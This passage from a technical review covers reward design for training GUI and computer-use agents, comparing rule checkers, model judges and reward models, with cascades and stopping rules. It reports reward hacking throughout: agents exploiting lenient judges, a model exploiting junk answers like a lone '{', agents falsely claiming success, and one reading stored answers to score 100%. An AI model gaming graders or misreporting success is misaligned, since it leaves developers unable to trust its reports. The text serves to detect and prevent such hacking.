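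| Grader used as reward | Rise in pass rate by that grader | Rise in pass rate by OSWorld's rules | Grader minus rules, start | Grader minus rules, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

At the start of training, CUAJudge passed fewer runs than the rules did, but by the end it passed many more. The pass rate under the rules rose only about a sixth as much as the rate under CUAJudge. Testing the judges on a fixed set of runs would not have predicted this. On the human-labelled runs in CUAStepBench, CUAJudge was more precise than SeekJudge with both of the models that Wan and colleagues tried (78.6% and 72.0%, against 68.6%). CUAStepBench somewhat favours CUAJudge, because it consists of runs on which an early version of SeekJudge was uncertain,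 but the two were about equally precise on AgentRewardBench.

Some of the unconfirmed rise may be real, since the rules also make mistakes. When a person rechecked 71 runs on which another judge and the benchmarks' rules disagreed, they agreed with the judge on 48. But the agent trained with CUAJudge also did worse on held-out tasks, succeeding in 25.1%, compared with 30.2% for the rule-trained agent and 31.6% for SeekJudge's. OS-Themis was strict throughout and showed little sign of exploitation, but its agent reached only 25.6%, so a grader that resists hacking can still produce a weaker agent if it misses much of the agent's real progress.

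*OpenWebRL* reports that a web agent trained on live websites earned higher rewards with an unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge than with GPT-4.1, but had a much lower success rate in separate evaluations. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem while developing GSAR for phones. The StepCritic judge rarely rejected good runs but often accepted failed ones, so reward curves overstated progress and the resulting agents were less reliable.

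An agent's average success rate can also rise while it gets worse at one kind of task. In ZeroGUI, Yang and colleagues raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld from 17.7% to 20.2%, but the published averages imply that its success on the 30 impossible tasks fell from about 90% to 70%. They suggest that the judge knew too little about the software to recognise an impossible task, or that false successes made the agent overconfident. An agent that gives up less often will also do worse on such tasks, even with a perfect grader.

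This evidence is thin because it covers only a few short training runs with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The curves show that the verdicts diverged from the truth, but not which behaviour caused this. UI-TARS-2 reports no substantial reward hacking, although its grader also accepted many failed runs.

### Which loophole an agent finds

Studies outside GUI work show more clearly how reward hacking starts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a model judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. They called the product of the two rates the pattern's exposure.

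The model exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. It started with the pattern that had the highest exposure in all 12, but with the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. A judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%.

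Exploitation occurred only on problems that the untrained model rarely solved, as the calculation for the Lowell task suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders for reasoning models, reports results that fit this pattern. A grader error triggered by the word "python" cut a model's success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. When an error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it, presumably because honest answers already earned more reward.

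Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on the worthless answers because it almost never produced them on its own (19 times in about 175,000 responses). GUI agents falsely claim success without such fine-tuning, and judges often accept the claims, so training is more likely to exploit false claims than a strange string of symbols. A developer can estimate the risk before training by sampling runs from the untrained agent, labelling the failures by type, and multiplying the frequency of each type by the share that the judge accepts.

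Reward hacking also occurs in tasks that involve images. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a vision-language model as the judge. The judge often marked the task as complete while the arm was still picking up the nut. The arm's rewards rose during training, but it never completed the task. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the format of its answers to questions about charts. Its reward grew 4.7-fold, while its accuracy grew only 1.1-fold.

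### Drift in the agent, the grader and the software

**The agent's runs drift away from those its reward model was trained on.** This can happen without any reward hacking, because a better agent reaches new screens and makes subtler mistakes. A reward model trained on clumsy early runs may have seen few mistakes of this kind.

Switching to a different judge model can change an agent's measured success rate even when the agent itself hasn't changed. On OSReward, GPT-5.4 accepts 87.3% of successful runs and 13.0% of failed ones, while GPT-5.2 accepts 73.0% and 7.8%. If an agent actually succeeded in 30% of its runs, switching from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 would raise its judged success rate from 27% to 35%. A developer who uses a commercial judge should therefore keep the exact same model version for the whole training run.

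Automatic prompt tuning carries a similar risk. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote a software-quality judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. The system replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, so the evaluation code recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 each time. This happened to lower the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the change.

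Hu and colleagues note that interfaces change through updates, redesigns and A/B tests that show users different versions. These changes can break a checker, and new content can make its stored answers wrong. If the checker then rejects every run, the agent receives no reward and appears to have stopped learning.

All three can move the reward curve, so a developer needs separate checks to distinguish them:

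| Check | What a changed result suggests |
|---|---|
| Grade the same saved runs again | The grader's model, prompt or code has changed |
| Replay a known correct solution in the live application | The interface or its content has changed |
| Have people label new runs from the current agent | The agent has moved, if the other two results are stable |

The saved runs should include several close to the pass mark, because obvious successes and failures may get the same verdicts even after the grader has changed. LLM judges sometimes give different verdicts when they grade the same run twice, so the developer should also measure how often this happens before training starts.

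### Retraining the grader on recent runs

A grader trained on the agent's own recent runs may learn to recognize the agent's latest failures. Hu and colleagues describe WebRL's reward model as trained on runs by the agent it grades, but this alone does not show that it helps to keep retraining the reward model as the agent trains.

The best GUI evidence comes from *OpenWebRL*, which trained a small judge on runs collected during online training and labeled by GPT-4.1. An agent trained with this judge averaged 68.3% on three web benchmarks, compared with 68.4% when GPT-4.1 was the judge, and its reward and success curves rose together. The unmodified 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge had led to reward hacking. This shows that a small judge can be stable after training on suitable runs. But the new judge also learned GPT-4.1's standards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of recent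 data.

*MobileRL* (2025) also built its phone reward model using runs from several versions of the developers' own agent. The developers chose the version of the reward model that was most accurate on 1,000 labelled runs, at 86%. The training curve was still less smooth than on another benchmark with rule-based rewards. SeekJudge's designers fitted its final scoring formula to about 1,000 runs by the untrained agents. On presentation tasks, this gave 38.8% success, compared with 36.5% for a formula fitted to other data, but the difference was not much larger than the normal variation between runs.

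Patching one loophole may lead the model to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, the model then exploited the pattern ranked next by predicted exposure in three of four runs. Developers should therefore remeasure the exposure of the remaining loopholes after each repair. Retraining the grader also changes the reward, so developers should score the saved runs with both the old and new graders before switching. Otherwise, a jump in reward at the switch could come from either the agent or the grader.

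### Keeping the agent near its starting model

The penalty that keeps a policy near its starting model usually measures the distance between the two by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with a weight β:

objective = average reward − β · KL(current model, starting model)

In the simplest case, where each run earns a reward of 1 or 0, the policy that maximises this objective multiplies the odds of an accepted run by e^(1/β). With β = 0.5, that factor is about 7.4, so a grader that accepts 1% of runs at the start would accept about 7% at the optimum. This limit applies equally to real and false successes, so a stronger penalty slows both hacking and learning.

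Yang and colleagues used a penalty in *ZeroGUI* and warn that removing it may let the policy drift. Their experiment compared two ways of calculating the penalty, with success rates of 27.2% and 26.1%, so it provides little evidence on whether the penalty prevents hacking. *OpenWebRL* and Wan and colleagues used no penalty. Training in *OpenWebRL* was stable with GPT-4.1 or the retrained judge, while Wan and colleagues saw reward hacking with CUAJudge. Grader quality seems to have mattered more than the penalty, but neither project tested the same weak grader with and without one.

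### Human checks and stopping rules

The most direct protection is a measure of success that never enters the reward. This can be a set of held-out tasks with hand-written checkers or a sample of runs that people grade without seeing the judge's verdict. The tasks should stay the same throughout training, but the agent must attempt them again at each check, because its earlier runs don't show how it behaves now.

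People can find hacking sooner by reviewing the runs where the reward has improved. Yao and colleagues propose the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the share of hacked answers among those that earn more than the starting model's did. For a GUI agent, reviewers would count how many of the tasks that the judge used to fail and now passes are still failures. Wan and colleagues' pass rates allow a rough estimate. The rule-based checks did not confirm 83% of the rise in pass rate under CUAJudge, compared with 31% under SeekJudge. Fifty reviewed runs would be enough to tell apart two graders that differ this much.

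Another useful test is to include tasks that no honest agent can pass, as Wahi does. Wahi's agents once scored 100% by reading stored answers, when their true success rate was 68%. A GUI version could ask the agent to mark a client's March invoice as paid when no such invoice exists. If the judge reports that the agent did so, there is a problem with the agent or the judge.

The developer should decide before training what result will stop it. Wahi raises a warning when the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't. This rule is too sensitive when applied to single checks, because a held-out score with no real trend will still fall by chance about half the time. Lyu and colleagues counted a loophole as exploited only after a rise of at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. A similar rule for GUI agents would pause training when the gap between judged and independently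 checked success has grown by five points twice in a row.

Wan and colleagues tested their agents every 15 steps. If the gap for CUAJudge grew steadily, this rule would have paused that run at about step 30 of 75 and let the SeekJudge and OS-Themis runs finish. This estimate is retrospective and comes from one set of experiments, so developers should base the threshold on how much repeated runs of their own agent vary.

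After pausing training, the safest course is to repair the grader and resume from a checkpoint saved before the gap opened. An agent resumed from the latest checkpoint would already use the exploit often. Lyu and colleagues cite research on coding agents in which hacking returned during reinforcement learning even though it made up only about 1% of the fine-tuning examples. For the same reason, the developer should remove the falsely accepted runs from any stored successes that later training will reuse.

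## Choosing and combining rewards for a training run

Repairing a grader halfway through training is expensive, so it is worth choosing one carefully at the start. The choice depends mainly on the task, and a training run with several kinds of task may need several graders. Hu and colleagues see a trend towards rewards with several tiers, because more reliable graders are harder to scale.

### Six questions about the task

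1. Can a program read the final state? If so, write a checker for every condition it can test, and use another grader only for what is left. In the Lowell task, a program can read the status cell, but a model has to look at the PDF to see whether the page is legible.
2. Will the environment still exist at grading time? If so, a judge can open files or menus to find what the screenshots don't show. If only recordings remain, the choice is between judges and reward models that read recordings.
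3. Is there one right answer? If so, store it and compare. A program can compare numbers and exact strings, while free text needs a model that compares meanings. If many results are acceptable, write a rubric from the instruction.
4. How long are the runs, and how often does the agent succeed? If most GRPO groups would contain no success, the developer needs easier tasks, credit for checkpoints or a step grader. Otherwise, an outcome reward may be enough.
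5. How many verdicts does training need, and how quickly? Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $250 for 3,000 verdicts, but for tens of thousands a cheaper judge or a trained reward model makes more sense. Slow verdicts also hold up training. Wan and colleagues start part of the grading while the agent is still working, which cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per interaction round.
6. What would a false success cost? Estimate precision from the grader's two recalls and the agent's success rate. Rewarding an occasional formatting slip may do little harm. If the agent could learn to report payments it never recorded, add a second grader whose mistakes have a different cause, or leave the task out.

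The table compares the main options. The prices are for the OSReward runs.

| Grader | What it can verify | Usual direction of error | Cost of a new task | Cost per verdict | Behaviour under optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Stored state and exact answers | Rejects valid alternatives, but also accepts flaws its author did not foresee | About two hours for an OSWorld check | Almost nothing, but it needs the final state | A loophole pays every time the agent uses it |
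| Judge | What the recording shows, plus hidden state if it can probe | Lenient (23 of 27 models on OSReward) | None, or a model-written rubric | $0.002 (Gemini 3 Flash) to $0.084 (Claude Opus 4.8) | CUAJudge's pass rate rose 30.1 points, while the rules' rose 5.1 |
| Outcome reward model | The same, on software like its training data | Depends on its labels; OS-Shepherd-9B errs about equally both ways | None on familiar software, new labelled runs elsewhere | About $0.001 (OS-Shepherd-9B) | SeekJudge's pass rate rose 13.7 points, while the rules' rose 9.5 |
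| Step grader | Whether an action helped, but not whether the task is done | Varies | None, or a list of milestones | Often at least one call per step | Can reward apparent progress in failed runs |

A developer should test candidate rewards on the agent's own tasks before choosing. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* used a judge because its tasks were too varied for state checks. It compared two judges' verdicts with human verdicts on an agent's attempts at 500 sampled tasks, then based its reward on WebJudge.

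### A different grader for each kind of task

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a division that largely follows the first and third questions:

| Task | Evidence available | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Browser games | Score, level and remaining lives in the game's memory | A script reads them |
| Finding information on the web | A reference answer | A judge compares the agent's answer with it |
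| General tasks on 690 websites | Neither | UI-TARS-2's own outcome model grades the run |

ByteDance made the second kind of task gradable by writing questions whose answers were already known. A model took facts about a person, band or other subject from a source such as Wikipedia, removed the most revealing ones, made the rest vaguer and turned them into a question. Checking for a matching answer would also reward an agent that already knew it, so ByteDance discarded questions that a model could easily answer from memory or with one search.

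In some settings, format rewards and length penalties discourage the agent from stopping too early or never stopping. ByteDance trained a separate specialist for each domain and then averaged their weights, because joint training was unstable and expensive. Training specialists separately also simplifies reward design, because a game score and an outcome model's estimate never have to share a scale. However, a specialist that learned to exploit its grader could pass that behavior on to the merged model.

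For tasks on the open web, a judge may be the only practical option. *Orchard* (2026) reports that an agent trained with judge-graded rewards beat its 235-billion-parameter teacher model by 3.3 points on Online-Mind2Web and 7.3 on DeepShop, another web benchmark.

### Several terms in one reward

Nong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CRAFT-GUI*, combined rules and a model's judgement to train phone agents on recorded steps. For actions, the reward is

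R = a · T + b · D + c · F + d · L

T is 1 if the agent chose the recorded kind of action. D is 1 if the details match. A click must land on the same interface element, and a swipe must be within 30° of the recorded direction. For typed text, the comparison covers meaning as well as characters. F is 1 if the answer has the required format, and L is a penalty that falls from 0 to −1 as the answer approaches its maximum length. The weights a to d set how much each term counts.

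For questions about a screen, such as when Lowell paid, a score for meaning, S, replaces the two action terms and has its own weight, e:

R = e · S + c · F + d · L

A small language model sets S between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.2, according to how closely the answer's meaning matches the reference. This avoids rejecting "the third of March" when the reference is "3 March".

The experiments do not show how much the model-graded term helps. Adding screen questions to the training data raised success on phone tasks from 73.2% to 75.7%, but this changed both the data and the reward. The length penalty had a much larger effect. Without it, the model produced endless, meaningless reasoning, and success was only 63.5%.

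Adding terms together can also make GRPO reinforce a failed attempt. Suppose a checker has a weight of 0.9 and a judge has a weight of 0.1, and all eight attempts at the Lowell task fail the check. If the judge accepts one of them, that attempt gets a reward of 0.1 and the other seven get zero. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the accepted failure gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone real success would get. Giving the judge a small weight doesn't prevent this when the other terms are tied, but multiplying the two scores does, because a failed check then makes the whole reward zero.

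### Letting the checker decide and the model assist

In Tencent's *UI-Mate* (2026), a program makes the final decision. Each training task comes with a checker that must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference solution. The agent that writes the checker sees the task specification but not how the reference solution was produced, which makes the checker less likely to require one particular route. In further tests, the checker must reject a correct result that has been altered to be subtly wrong and accept a different result that is still correct.

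A model can then spread the credit across steps, but it cannot change the outcome. It gives each step a weight of zero or more, and the weights in a run average one. In a failed Lowell run, typing "paid" could get a small weight, and so little of the negative advantage, but it could not get a positive one. It could if a process reward were added to the outcome. Because of this safeguard, the method does not help when every attempt fails. Tencent also does not divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward stay small.

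Tencent uses a multimodal judge to filter the runs that the agent imitates before reinforcement learning. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar use at Ant Group. A model lists the key points of a task, such as opening the right group chat, entering the text and confirming that the post appeared, then looks for each one in successive parts of the run. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a multimodal judge decides the ambiguous ones. This sorts runs into completed, partial, infeasible and failed, and people or programs can repair the partial ones for later use. Ant Group does not use these verdicts directly as training labels. A false success therefore adds one bad example to the pool, and the agent cannot search for more like it.

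Other developers use a model to improve the rules themselves. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each new task several times, and both a checker and a judge score every attempt. The judge can detect, for example, that a chart has the right values but no axis labels. The task is accepted for training if the two average scores are close and each grader passes some attempts and fails others. If the averages are far apart, the task goes back for repair. The judge thus helps find gaps in the checker before the agent can exploit them. *UI-Mem* (2026) instead turns what happened on the screen into text and checks it against a list of essential states. Its developers found this more accurate than giving a model all the screenshots.

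### Rules against model-based rewards

Wan and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, training agents in the same setup with rewards from either OSWorld's rules or SeekJudge, which uses a model. Across two agents and three applications, the agents trained with SeekJudge had a success rate on held-out tasks 3.3 percentage points higher than that of the rule-trained agents (standard error 1.15 points), but the rule-trained agents did better on the training tasks. SeekJudge's reward also depended partly on the rules, because OSWorld's checkers labelled the runs used to fit its scoring formula.

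Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on AndroidWorld, where rule-based rewards beat the GSAR judge by about three tasks. Neither kind of reward is better everywhere, and the quality of the particular rules and judge probably matters more than which kind is used.

A second experiment varied how much detail the reward contained. It trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the presentation program Impress:

| Reward | Success on held-out tasks |
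|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules, pass or fail | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score plus average step score | 38.8% |

Repeated runs had a standard deviation of about two points, so the continuous score alone made no clear difference. The full version's lead over the rules is much larger than that noise, but it was measured with one agent and one application.

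### A cascade for 50,000 runs

A cascade uses cheap graders first and saves expensive ones for the runs where they are most useful. Suppose a developer has 50,000 runs to grade, under these assumptions:

- The agent succeeds in 10% of runs, so 5,000 are good and 45,000 are failures.
- A general rule rejects 60% of the failures and no good runs. It tests only what every success requires, such as whether any file changed. The 60% is illustrative, and the calculation ignores the cost of writing and running the rule.
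- OS-Shepherd-9B grades the remaining 23,000 runs. It accepts 86.6% of good runs and 14.0% of failures, at $1.36 per 1,019 runs.
- Claude Opus 4.8 reviews some of those verdicts. It accepts 91.1% of good runs and 11.1% of failures, at $86.04 per 1,019 runs.
- The recalls and prices that Sun and colleagues measured on OSReward still apply, and the graders' mistakes are independent.

After the rule, 5,000 good runs and 18,000 failures remain. OS-Shepherd accepts 4,330 of the good runs and 2,520 of the failures.

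The obvious runs to review are the disagreements, in which the rule found nothing wrong but the reward model rejected the run. There are 16,150 of them. Opus would rescue 610 good runs but also admit 1,718 more failures. Reviewing the 6,850 runs that OS-Shepherd accepted works much better:

| Method | Good runs rewarded | False successes | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Shepherd on all 50,000 runs | 4,330 | 6,300 | 41% | $67 |
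| Opus on all 50,000 runs | 4,555 | 4,995 | 48% | $4,222 |
| Rule, then OS-Shepherd | 4,330 | 2,520 | 63% | $31 |
| Same, with Opus reviewing disagreements | 4,940 | 4,238 | 54% | $1,394 |
| Same, with Opus reviewing acceptances | 3,945 | 280 | 93% | $609 |

Even with a perfect human reviewer, the fourth method would reward 2,520 failed runs along with all 5,000 successful ones, because OS-Shepherd had already accepted those failures and nobody would review them. The review would also take about 4,300 hours at 16 minutes per run, a rate based on the time Sun and colleagues spent labelling each run with three annotators. Reviewing disagreements makes more sense when the main problem is successful runs going unrewarded, or when the aim is to find faults in the rule.

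The 93% depends heavily on independence, which judges lack. If two judges are each right 90% of the time, the κ of about 0.71 between OSReward's top judges implies that one repeats roughly three in ten of the other's mistakes, instead of one in ten. The rule may overlap with the reward model too, since a failure that is clear to a simple rule is probably clear to OS-Shepherd. The next table applies these possibilities to the last method, keeping the number of good runs at 3,945:

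| How the graders' mistakes overlap | False successes | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 280 | 93% | $609 |
| Opus accepts 30% of the failures that OS-Shepherd accepted | 756 | 84% | $609 |
| Same, and the rule catches only failures that OS-Shepherd would have rejected anyway | 1,890 | 68% | $928 |
| Same rule overlap, and OS-Shepherd accepts every failure that Opus would accept | 4,995 | 44% | $928 |

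In the worst case, the cascade leaves as many false successes as Opus would alone. Each grader's overall accuracy is the same in all four rows, so testing the graders separately would not reveal which row applies.

Harder runs would also lower precision, even if mistakes were independent. If the 23,000 runs that pass the rule were like OSReward's hard set, the cascade would reward about 2,310 good runs and about as many failed ones.

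Human time is therefore best spent reviewing a random sample of the runs that passed every stage. Reviewing 100 such runs at 16 minutes each takes about 27 hours. Reviewers would expect to find about 7 false successes if the mistakes were independent, 16 in the second case, 32 in the third and 56 in the worst. If the count is high, the developer should replace a grader with one that uses different evidence, such as a judge that opens the PDF instead of reading the agent's account of saving it.
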